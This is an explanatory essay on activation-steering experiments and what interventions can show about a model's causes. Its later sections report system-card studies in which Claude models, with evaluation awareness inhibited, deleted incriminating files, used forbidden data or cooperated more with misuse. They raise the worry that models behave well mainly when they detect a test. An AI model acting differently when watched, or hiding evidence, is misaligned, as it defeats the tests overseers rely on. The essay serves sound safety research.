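Adding the vector has an effect that adding a random vector of the same size does not reproduce. Flipping the vector's sign reverses the effect, which is hard to explain as general disruption. This is good evidence that the direction carries some information about the output language.

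The evidence from removing the direction is more mixed on whether the network relies on it. When the direction was removed at early and middle layers, the model kept writing Chinese, either because it didn't need the direction there or because later layers restored the information from elsewhere in the residual stream. Removing the direction at the last layer switched most of the output away from Chinese. But the network computes its token scores immediately after that layer, so this result shows that the scores depend on the direction but doesn't show how the model selected a language.

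### Choosing vectors to compare with

A random vector of equal length is a weak control. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 1/64 with any given direction, including those that later layers use. If the random vector doesn't produce the effect, that shows length alone isn't enough, but many vectors unrelated to the named concept might still produce it.

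Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used harder controls on four chat models and seven behaviours, including flattery and refusal. For one control, he shuffled the labels before averaging, so he computed the vector in the same way but from two sets that no longer differed in the behaviour. For another, he matched control vectors to the real ones by how much they changed the model's predictions on unrelated text, which excludes directions that later layers ignore. The real vectors did substantially better than either control or random vectors of the same length.

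Comparisons of this kind do not always favour the vector under test. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested *function vectors*, which are meant to carry a task such as translation. They gave the model prompts containing ten worked examples and a query, with the examples' answers either correct or shuffled among them. They computed a vector from the outputs of selected attention heads on correct prompts and added it to the run on a shuffled prompt. As a reference, they measured the gain from replacing the last token's activation with the one from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every later one.

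The function vector for English-to-Spanish translation in a Llama model achieved 82 per cent of this reference effect, and the model responded selectively to the task's own direction. The function vector for putting verbs into the past tense in a Qwen model achieved 54 per cent, but the model also responded to several other non-random directions of the same length. The vector's success in Qwen is therefore not good evidence that the effect is specific to the task direction.

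### How large is the push?

Steering doses in raw units can't be compared across models, because larger models have longer residual-stream vectors. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) therefore expresses the dose as a fraction of that length. For a causal claim, it also requires that a direction for Paris raise the score of Paris relative to Tokyo, that the direction for Tokyo do the reverse, and that random directions do neither.

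*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) runs a similar test on a direction that a probe had learned for whether an answer is correct. The probe learned from 200 questions, and the steering test used 617 others, with 20 doses from −25 to 25 per cent of the average activation's length. Only the learned direction had a statistically significant effect. Going from the lowest dose to the highest changed the result by −0.8 percentage points for a random direction and −0.3 for a direction at right angles to the learned one. In all six models tested, the learned direction's effect exceeded that of the direction at right angles by at least 4 percentage points.

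A vector that is short relative to the stream can still be a large change compared with the usual differences between inputs, since much of the stream's length may hardly vary between them. Shih and colleagues measured how far the activation moves when the correct prompt replaces the shuffled one. Their effective vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Mishra and colleagues proved that any steering edit almost surely creates a state that no prompt produces, so the size of the departure is more informative than the fact that it occurs. The vectors had little effect when Shih and colleagues shrank them to natural size. Transplanting the whole activation from the correct prompt at that one layer achieved less than 2 per cent of the reference effect.

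So these vectors did not work by recreating the state the network reaches at that layer when it does the task. They may still point in a direction the network uses. On a correct prompt, later layers can keep collecting information from the worked examples, and an edit to one token at one layer has to make up for all of that information. Shih and colleagues chose the two settings because steering worked well there, so the figures do not show how common such large doses are.

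A dose-response curve is most useful if it includes the range the network covers without steering. A steady change in behaviour within that range is evidence that ordinary variation along the direction affects behaviour. If the change begins only far outside that range, the curve shows only that the vector can control the steered network's output.

### Testing what later steps do with the edit

The same researchers built a case in which an edit does behave like a change of concept. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. One bit of the state depends on the order of the moves. They flipped this bit in the activations at the token where the model had just written it, without changing the text.

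If later computation uses the edited value as the state, the model should apply the next move to the flipped bit. On two versions of the task, it did so in 80 and 91 per cent of the cases where flipping the bit changes the result, compared with about 2 per cent for random edits of the same number of dimensions. When the researchers kept the edit and changed the next move, the prediction changed to match, which would not happen if the vector only pushed towards one answer.

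A function vector for one version of the same task produced the target state in 64.3 per cent of new examples, compared with 80 per cent for the direct edit. Although the success rates were similar, the edits were very different. The function vector was about twice as long as the direct edit, and at most 13.4 per cent of its squared length lay in the 16-dimensional subspace that carried the bit. Shih and colleagues don't rule out that later layers convert the vector into the right bit, or that the model has a second place for the bit.

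### One vector, several concepts

A difference between two averages contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of texts. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) splits such vectors into separate directions. From medical research questions in the PubMedQA dataset, it recovers directions for signalling pathways, disease, treatment and the framing of research. Adding the original vector pushes on all of them at once, so its success does not show which one was responsible. (The directions were broadly similar when the procedure was repeated with another random seed, but their number and detail varied.)

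Side effects on unrelated tasks can reveal some of this mixing. Raj chose doses that kept the drop in scores on three tests of general knowledge and reasoning within a limit, then tested the same doses on new questions. The gains in behaviour carried over well, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the two sets of data. It was harder to improve behaviour while keeping the drop in scores within the limit. With a limit of 1 percentage point, 37.5 per cent of the nonzero settings did both, and with a limit of 3 points, 72.7 per cent did.

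Some failures at the tighter budget may not reflect real damage, because Raj required the lower confidence bound to stay within it. If an edit changed 4 per cent of 1,500 answers, half for the better and half for the worse, the net change would be zero, but the lower bound would be about 1 point below zero. He also found settings that met the budget but still degraded performance on tasks outside the three tests. This could happen because the vector contains other concepts or because the unedited network also uses the named concept in those tasks, and the damage alone doesn't show which.

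### Prompts on which steering backfires

Steering can produce the intended shift on average and still have the opposite effect on many prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) trained vectors on 250 examples per dataset and tested each on 500 more. Depending on the dataset, between 3 and 50 per cent of the test examples shifted away from the intended behaviour. Even on the six datasets where steering worked best on average, 9.5 to 22.5 per cent did. On the six where it worked worst, about half did, so the vector's intended direction was of little use for predicting its effect on a given prompt.

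Steering was more reliable when the individual activation differences that were averaged pointed in similar directions, and when the two sets of activations were well separated along the averaged direction. Researchers can check both conditions before steering. If the individual differences point in different directions, there may be no single direction that represents the behaviour across the dataset, and the average is then a poor summary.

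Changes of wording seem to matter less for simple tasks. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) made function vectors from prompts in one wording and tested them on prompts in others. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy at forming plurals was 84.5 per cent on the same wording and 88.7 per cent on different ones. Accuracy at English-to-Spanish translation dropped from 83.3 to 65.6 per cent. These figures are also averages, and Nadaf notes that steering could still backfire on individual examples.

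### Steering where the answer can't be decoded

Nadaf mostly found tasks where steering worked but the answer could not be decoded, the reverse of what he had expected. He decoded with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final step, the conversion into token scores, to the residual stream at an intermediate layer. Decoding counted as a success if the right token was among the top ten in more than 10 per cent of examples at the best layer, and steering did if its accuracy exceeded 10 per cent.

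| Result over 12 tasks and 6 models | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both succeed | 58 |
| Steering succeeds, decoding fails | 10 |
| Decoding succeeds, steering fails | 3 |
| Both fail | 1 |

The clearest mismatch was in naming capitals with the base Llama model, where steering reached 88.0 per cent accuracy and the logit lens never exceeded 5.6 per cent. Nadaf concludes that function vectors act as instructions, such as "find the capital", which the remaining layers carry out. When he applied the lens to the vectors themselves, it gave mostly unrelated tokens, even for vectors that steered with over 90 per cent accuracy.

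This reading is plausible and makes the mismatch less surprising, because the lens was used to detect the answer, while the vector was supposed to encode the task. A probe that detects which task the model is doing would be a closer match.

The lens can also miss information that is present. Nadaf trained a small nonlinear probe, with a control on shuffled labels, and the probe recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. For first letters in the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, the lens found the right letter in 8.1 per cent of examples, the probe in 91.2 per cent and the control in 34.6 per cent. Nadaf takes the five recoveries as evidence of a nonlinear code, but he did not report a trained linear probe for comparison, so the letter might lie along a linear direction that the model's final step doesn't use.

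Some of the gap may come from the scoring. For capitals, steering succeeded if the answer appeared anywhere in the first five generated tokens, but the lens covered only candidates for the next token. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's actual next-token scores, yet the highest figure Nadaf reports for capitals in steered runs is 7.8 per cent. So the steered model may often have written another token first and named the capital afterwards.

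His stated baselines were runs without steering, with and without worked examples. They did not include random vectors, so the ten cases show that the vectors have an effect, but not that the effect is specific to those vectors.

### Decoding where steering doesn't help

Two other studies found the mismatch that Nadaf had expected. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) studied medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually gets right but sometimes gets wrong in a long chain of reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6 per cent accuracy, only 4.9 points better than always guessing the more common kind. A different probe distinguished them from correct answers with 81.5 per cent accuracy.

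Liu then tried to correct the errors with 29 combinations of vector, layer and dose on 1,273 questions. None reliably improved accuracy. The main version changed it by −0.2 points, with a confidence interval from −2.8 to 2.4. In the three conditions he examined more closely, the edits changed 38 to 56 per cent of the answers, but they made at least as many correct answers wrong as they corrected.

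Removing the direction instead of adding it lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. In a control on 300 questions, removing it lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, while removing each of ten random directions raised accuracy by 0.3 on average. So the direction matters to the output, although adding it doesn't repair the errors. Liu considers two explanations, and the results fit both. The error signal may be entangled with the computation that the model needs for any answer, since 88 per cent of the vector's squared length was shared with vectors for other kinds of error. Or the model may need the direction itself to reason correctly.

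A fixed vector may also be too crude. Liu trained a small network to adjust each activation depending on its current value, which raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers and damaging 104. This suggests that different errors need different corrections. Constant steering may also begin too early. At the end of the question, before the model began its answer, a probe was barely better than chance, so the signal arises during the reasoning. In a separate test, steering only the first half of the answer did more harm than steering only the second half.

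Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, started from the finding that human gamblers take more risk after an unsettled loss than after a settled one. In Gemma 3 4B, a direction at layer 18 put settled and unsettled outcomes in the right order for 75 to 93 per cent of new prompt pairs. But when they steered along it, the median change in the model's wager was zero at every dose. The average wager, on a scale from 1 to 1,000 francs, rose by 11.80 at a dose of −50 and by 12.80 at +150, so steering in opposite directions did not have opposite effects.

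They think the direction tracks the meaning of the prompt but doesn't affect the choice of a number. They also argue that weak steering can't explain the result, because even a small effect should reverse when the sign of the steering is reversed. That argument is not decisive, since noise can hide the sign of a very small effect.

Walsh and Barkett's data suggest that the steering was weak. On the prompts that asked for wagers, settled and unsettled versions differed by an average of 137 along the direction. If the doses are in the same units, the largest was about equal to this natural difference. This makes the experiment a reasonable test of whether natural variation at that layer and token affects the wager, and it found no reliable effect. The result is only weak evidence that no dose would work, because the function vectors that Shih and colleagues tested also did almost nothing at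 natural size and had to be 26 or 77 times as large to work. Walsh and Barkett limit the null result to one model, one layer and edits at the final token.

### None of 400 answers changed

When steering fails, the result is evidence about the network only if the edit could have produced a change. Researchers can check this with a *positive control*, which applies the same method where they expect an effect.

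Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, asked whether probes on a model's chain of thought detect a decision about the answer or just the name that the model is about to write. To test this causally, they steered layer 20 of Qwen3.5-4B by adding a vector 40 per cent as long as the activation, in the direction that most increased their probe's preference for another candidate. They had specified in advance, as a check, that steering where the model writes its final answer should be able to change that answer, but it changed none of 400 answers.

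The same steering changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases when applied at other positions, so the software was working to some extent. Han and colleagues still recorded the test as "uninterpretable" and drew no causal conclusion either way. Without the check, they could have taken the failure of a method that barely worked as evidence that the decoded answer has no influence.

As an exploratory step, they then tried a stronger edit, replacing the whole activation just before one name with the activation from just before another name in the same text. The model wrote the second name next in 70.0 per cent of cases, compared with 8.6 per cent when the replacement came from a random position and 0.3 per cent when they added noise of the same size. So edits at this layer can change what the model writes. But, as they point out, an activation just before a name has to contain what later layers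 need to write that name, so the swap doesn't identify a separate decision. The final answer changed in only 0.5 per cent of cases. They don't treat this as proof that the edit has no effect on the answer, because they hadn't decided in advance how small an effect would count as none.

The positive controls in the other two studies are weaker than they may appear. Walsh and Barkett asked Gemma to classify each outcome as settled or unsettled. Steering raised the share it called settled from 14.0 to 19.8 per cent, but they used a slightly different direction, and some prompts contained the instruction twice. Without steering, Gemma was right only 52 per cent of the time, so it made little use of the decodable property when asked about it directly.

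Liu used refusal as a control. On 50 borderline requests, steering raised the number of refusals from 4 to at most 9, and steering in the opposite direction had no clear effect. This is some evidence that the code worked. But he steered refusal at layers 26 to 28 with doses of up to 6, while the medical vectors acted mostly around layers 15 to 17 with doses of up to 3. Liu acknowledges that the control validates the code but not the difficulty of the medical task. To check the layer and dose as well, he would need a behaviour known to respond to steering at the layers and doses used for the medical vectors, over an equally long answer.

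## From an intervention's effect to the cause of deployed behaviour

The experiments so far measured what a network does after someone edits it. People who rely on a deployed model usually want to know why the unedited model behaves as it does with its users. To get from one to the other, a researcher needs five premises:

1. Editing the component changed the behaviour in tests.
2. The edited state resembles states that the network reaches without edits.
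3. The change ran through the pathway that the unedited network uses.
4. On the test prompts, natural variation in the component accounts for the behaviour.
5. The test prompts represent deployment.

The experiment supports the conclusion that the component causes the behaviour in deployment if and only if all five premises hold. The conclusion may still be true when a premise fails. For example, self-repair can hide the effect of a component that matters, which makes premise 1 fail.

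### Five mistakes about refusals

Suppose a chatbot refuses some requests and a researcher suspects that one component causes the refusals. In each of these invented cases, a different premise fails and nothing else is wrong.

*Premise 1.* Because the chatbot draws its words at random from its probabilities, the unedited version refuses between 8 and 17 of the 100 prompts, depending on the run. It refused 12 before the edit and 15 after it, so the researcher hasn't shown that the edit had any effect.

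*Premise 2.* The component outputs a number r, and the chatbot refuses if (r − 2)² is greater than 1. On natural inputs r lies between 0 and 2, so the chatbot refuses when r is below 1. When the researcher sets r to 5, the chatbot refuses because (5 − 2)² = 9. She concludes that high values of r cause refusals. The edit worked through the ordinary pathway, and r does determine the natural refusals, but those refusals come from low values of r.

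*Premise 3.* The component outputs two numbers. The first is 1 if the request is dangerous, and the second is 1 if the message is readable. The chatbot refuses both dangerous requests and garbled messages. To learn how it refuses dangerous requests, the researcher takes harmless, readable ones, changes the component's output from (0, 1) to (0, 0), and finds that the chatbot refuses. The state (0, 0) is natural because garbled messages produce it, but this also means that the intervention triggered the mechanism for refusing garbled messages, not the one for refusing dangerous requests.

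*Premise 4.* The chatbot refuses if r is 1 or a separate keyword filter fires. In tests on a fair sample of 10,000 real requests, it refuses 500, 490 because of the filter and 10 because of r. Setting r to 1 makes it refuse every request, by the ordinary route and in a state that occurs naturally, but r accounts for only 2 per cent of the refusals in the sample.

*Premise 5.* The researcher tests short questions, on which r accounts for every refusal. Most users send long documents, on which r is always 0 and any refusal comes from the filter.

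The example for premise 4 shows the difference between "can cause" and "does cause". Setting r to 1 on harmless requests shows that r can cause a refusal. To find out how often it does, the researcher should start from the 500 actual refusals and set r to 0, which changes only ten of them. (If another component can compensate for r, even this test may give too low a figure.)

### What a patch settles

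Some researchers make strong claims for interventions. According to van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, activation patching allows "definitive causal claims", whereas probes and similar tools only identify correlations. They measure denoising by the share of the right answer's probability that it restores:

effect = (P(patched) − P(corrupted)) / (P(clean) − P(corrupted))

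If the right answer has a probability of 0.82 on the clean prompt, 0.02 on the corrupted one and 0.62 after the patch, the effect is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75.

There is a good case for the word "definitive", because the corrupted and patched runs differ only in the patched activation and its downstream effects. A patch can therefore settle premise 1 for the prompts tested. But van Duijn and colleagues also treat a restored answer as verifying that the component is responsible for the task, which the score can't show. In the max(A, B) network described earlier, A and B each score 1, although either alone would have been enough to produce the answer.

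Joshi and colleagues make the narrower claim that patching identifies an average effect over the tested prompts. They say it doesn't show that a component is necessary or that no other component could take its place. They also say it doesn't answer counterfactual questions about single cases, such as whether a particular output would have been harmful if nobody had intervened. The paper's conference abstract puts the limit somewhat differently, describing counterfactuals as predictions of behaviour on unseen examples.

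The first version seems too pessimistic about changes to a vector, because the researcher can make the change on that prompt and observe the result. It is harder to say what else should stay fixed, a problem Joshi and colleagues also raise. In the smallest Pythia model discussed earlier, ablating the retrieval heads lowered the logit difference when the experimenters held later heads fixed, but not when those heads could respond. Both results are correct, but they answer different counterfactual questions. Questions about a property are harder still. "Would the model have refused if it had not classified the request as a test?" cannot be answered until someone establishes which change to the activations corresponds to that classification.

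In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely. Joshi and colleagues see this result as a sign of unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

### Locating a fact and editing it

Research on factual recall gives an example of how easily one causal result can be mistaken for another. Meng and colleagues (2022) patched many parts of a model and found that patching MLPs in the middle layers often restored a fact the model could no longer retrieve. Van Duijn and colleagues say this shows that facts are often localised there. If so, those layers should be the best place to edit a fact.

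Hase and colleagues tested this in 2023 and found that the patching results gave almost no guidance about which layer to edit. Both measurements were right, but patching showed where restoring an activation brings back the old answer, while editing showed where changing the weights can override it. Makelov and colleagues later found disconnected directions in GPT2-XL, which show one way a layer can override a fact it doesn't store.

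Successful edits can also fail to generalise. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which edited models reverted to the original fact when the question was paraphrased. They suggest that steering needs less precision than editing, since it may need only the subspace that related concepts share, while editing one fact may require isolating it from related facts. This would explain why steering sometimes works where editing fails, but they offer it as a question for research.

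### Eighty-five circuits for one small task

More than one explanation may fit a network, even if the network passes every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough for them to try every possible circuit. When they ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, 85 circuits reproduced the network's answers perfectly. On average, the neurons in each of these circuits could be read as logic gates in about 536 different ways.

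They also worked in the other direction, starting from two different algorithms for XOR and looking for activations that matched the algorithms' variables. Both algorithms reached perfect interchange intervention accuracy, in a total of 159 different placements. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when they trained a network on several logic gates at once, up to four, perhaps because such a network has less spare capacity.

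These totals overstate how many mechanisms there are. Two circuits count as different if they differ by one connection, so many of the 85 may share the same core. Running a circuit alone also tests only whether it is enough to produce the behaviour, not whether the removed parts contribute when they are present. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal justification for whatever an explanation leaves out. The perfect scores for two algorithms are harder to dismiss, because interchange interventions are supposed to distinguish between algorithms.

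Results in larger models differ. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports structurally different but interchangeable circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also found that reasonable changes to the analysis produced different circuits, but these were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. In one of the paper's studies, zero ablation and resample ablation gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

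Joshi and colleagues compare this situation to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, but only one of which is magnetised. Only an experiment with a magnet distinguishes them. Similarly, showing that a circuit can produce the behaviour can't support premise 3 if another circuit would pass the same test. The researcher needs an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results.

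### Asking researchers to state their assumptions

As a remedy, Lin and Liu (2026) propose in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that interpretability researchers adopt a practice from economics, where authors who claim a causal effect normally state what must be true for their data to identify it. Researchers would say whether their claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one assumption or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusion changes if an assumption fails.

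They list three assumptions for activation patching: that the chosen components include all the causal pathways, that patching does not activate a dormant parallel circuit, and that the metric measures the behaviour in question. The second is close to premise 3. None covers premise 5, so researchers could defend all three and still have tested the wrong prompts.

Lin and Liu have limited evidence that papers omit such statements. In the first audit, one person coded ten papers that they had selected deliberately. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions. In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and other metadata. They again found no such section, but an abstract would rarely reveal whether the paper contained one. The coders often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's kappa was 0.26,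 where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements, 19 or 26 of the 30 papers treated a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separately stating assumptions.

Lin and Liu acknowledge most of these limits and say that their argument doesn't depend on the counts. That seems right, because the five premises are needed regardless of how many papers state them. They also anticipate the objection that authors would paste in standard wording and ask reviewers to look for assumptions that some result could contradict.

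### When control is enough

A developer who plans to deploy the edited model doesn't need several of the premises. Suppose she adds a vector to make a chatbot more polite and deploys it with that vector. The edited states are then the chatbot's normal states. She needs to know that the edit works (premise 1) and that her tests represent the chatbot's users (premise 5), but not how the unedited chatbot produced polite answers.

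Joshi and colleagues attribute a general version of this view to Nanda and colleagues (2025). On this view, researchers should choose test tasks on which success would mean progress towards their real goal, and judge methods by their results on those tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if the test rules out explanations that would pass it and then fail at the real goal. They point to steering vectors and probes that worked in tests but failed when the inputs changed.

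Knowing the mechanism can help predict such failures. Testing on more varied inputs also finds them if they are common enough to appear. Mechanistic evidence is more valuable where testing is weakest, as with rare behaviour or behaviour that depends on whether the model is being tested.

Méloux and colleagues regard the dispute over the "interpretability illusion" as settled once each side states the purpose of its explanation. This settles whether an edit along a dormant direction is useful, but not whether the MLP in GPT-2 small takes part in the IOI task. Controlling the model's behaviour with such an edit doesn't show that the MLP takes part.

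### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 during safety tests

A safety test is meant to show how a model will behave in deployment, but it fails to do so if the model behaves well only when it detects a test. Researchers use the term *evaluation awareness* when a model's output or activations distinguish tests from ordinary use, and call it *verbalised* when the model writes that it may be under test. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's safety report on its own model, describes an attempt to measure how much evaluation awareness affects the model's behaviour by steering against it.

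Anthropic tested 14 vectors. Ten came from sparse autoencoders, including features the researchers had labelled "fake or suspicious content" and "fictional content and entities". Four of these ten had become more active on safety tests during training. The remaining four of the 14 came from pairs of prompts. For one pair, the researchers subtracted the activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario" from the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario". They then steered in the opposite direction at every token.

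The main test used 100 invented scenarios in which the model, acting as an agent with access to files and email, has an opportunity to misbehave. The card calls these synthetic honeypots.

| Test | Unsteered: wrote that it may be a test | Unsteered: misconduct | Steered: misconduct | Older model, Claude Sonnet 4: misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0 to 9%, depending on the vector | about 11% |
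| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

On the honeypots, all 14 vectors reduced verbalised awareness, but only some led to misconduct. In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files. With one vector inhibited, it did its routine work and then deleted the files.

### The five premises applied

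Premise 1 holds for the honeypots. The model always chose its most likely next token, so random sampling can't explain the change. Anthropic also steered along ten random autoencoder features of the same length as the chosen ones. These reduced verbalised awareness less and produced no misconduct. The control is weaker for the four vectors from prompt pairs, because the random features did not match their varying lengths. The size of the effect on new scenarios is also uncertain, because a model with a true misconduct rate of 3 per cent would show no misconduct in 100 independent scenarios about one time in twenty.

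There is less evidence for premise 2. Anthropic tuned the steering strength to get the largest visible effect without making the output much less coherent. That is reasonable for finding out what a model can do, but it doesn't keep the edit within the activation's natural range. Mishra and colleagues cite this experiment when they warn against assuming that some prompt could also produce the steered behaviour, though their theorem doesn't establish how far the steered states were from natural ones.

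Premise 3 is the most doubtful. The steered model deleted the files without writing any reasoning about it, whereas Anthropic notes that the unsteered model usually writes some when it misbehaves on such prompts. The edit may have made the model take every available action, or it may have damaged its reasoning. In another scenario, though, the steered model wrote that it was violating a data policy and then used the forbidden data anyway. Anthropic also considers whether its vectors encode ethical behaviour along with evaluation awareness. It thinks this is less likely because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad conduct, but says it can't rule this out.

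For premise 4, Anthropic looked at natural variation in responses. It sampled ten responses to each honeypot from an earlier version of the model, because the final version mentioned a test in too many of its responses. Among the responses that didn't mention a test, it checked whether the activity of four features predicted misconduct. The features predicted it weakly, though better than chance, and the predictions were worse when the researchers used activations from the prompt alone. Anthropic concludes that the features explain a small but nonzero part of the variation.

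A weak correlation here is compatible with a large effect. If nearly every honeypot activates these features strongly, there is little variation to correlate with behaviour, just as researchers could learn little about the effect of smoking by studying only heavy smokers. The correlation could also overstate the effect. Before the model responds, all ten runs of one prompt have identical activations, so any correlation with those activations must come from differences between prompts. For example, an obviously criminal scenario might both look more artificial and be easier to refuse.

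Premise 5 is also weak. Anthropic says that the honeypots closely resemble scenarios it used in training, and that even a good understanding of behaviour in contrived tests isn't enough to give confidence about real use. It concludes overall that the model's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness. The experiment supports the claim that these edits can cause misconduct on some honeypots. It is weaker evidence that evaluation awareness prevents misconduct in the unedited model, and it doesn't show how often the model would misbehave in deployment.

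### Critics and later models

Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested the model independently, shared this worry and could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, argued that awareness was probably not the main reason for the improvement over earlier models, because the model also did better on some tests that gave it too little context to tell them from real use. This observation is useful because it involves no edit to the model, but it depends on his judgement that the model could not tell the difference.

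Anthropic repeated the experiment on later models. Its card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes another study of inhibited evaluation awareness, and it applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 in automated audits and in tests of agentic misconduct, deception, flattery and biology knowledge. Inhibiting the representations in Opus 4.6 modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour in the audits, especially cooperation with misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere. The effect on deception was slightly larger in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models, though Anthropic still called it modest.

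Anthropic offered two readings of the result for Opus 4.6. One is that the model might be more willing to help with misuse in realistic conditions than the tests suggested. The other is that considering whether a request is a test might be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do so in deployment too. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz objects that it shouldn't be hard to test which reading is right. He also reports that steering reduced verbalised awareness but sometimes had little effect on unverbalised awareness. If so, steering may have changed what the model writes about tests more than whether it distinguishes them from real use.

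*Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on the next system card, reports that Opus 4.8 verbalised evaluation awareness more often than Opus 4.7, although one automated audit suggested the opposite. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic's methods underestimate evaluation awareness, and that the automated evaluators' agreement may reflect shared assumptions because they come largely from the same family of models. It does not claim that the model is unsafe, only that some conclusions are too confident. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5's activations largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but that evaluation awareness had so far shown only modest effects on behaviour.

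### Checking the edit against natural variation

The observation about Sonnet 5 supplies something that steering alone can't, which is a comparison between tests and real use in the unedited model. A researcher can combine such a comparison with an edit by measuring the same quantity in both. She first steers by small amounts, within the natural range, to estimate how much the behaviour changes per unit. Then she measures how far tests and real use differ along the same direction. If the effect is roughly proportional to the dose,

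predicted difference in behaviour = effect per unit × natural difference in units

Suppose that lowering the activation by one unit raises the rate of misconduct by 2 percentage points, and that the activation is half a unit lower in real use than in tests. She would then expect the rate to be 1 point higher in real use. If she finds an increase of about 1 point on otherwise similar tasks, the steering result and the observation support each other. If she finds an increase of 5 points, something else accounts for most of it. If she finds no increase, the steering may have worked through another pathway, or other differences between tests and real use may cancel the effect.

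The tasks have to be similar because real users rarely present a model with an easy opportunity to cover up a crime. One way to match the tasks more closely is to write pairs of prompts with the same task and opportunity, where only one contains signs of a test, such as placeholder company names. The researcher should also measure the activation before the model starts its response. Otherwise, as Anthropic points out, the features may only encode what the model has already written about being tested. She also needs many transcripts. If misconduct occurs once in 10,000 cases, she would have to read about 30,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it even once.

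The two readings of the Opus 4.6 result also predict different patterns in transcripts from deployment. If evaluation awareness is part of how the model recognises misuse, the activation should be about as high on real misuse attempts as on test versions of them, and higher when the model refuses than when it complies. If the model instead responds to signs of testing, the activation should be much lower on the real attempts, and the model should comply with more of them.
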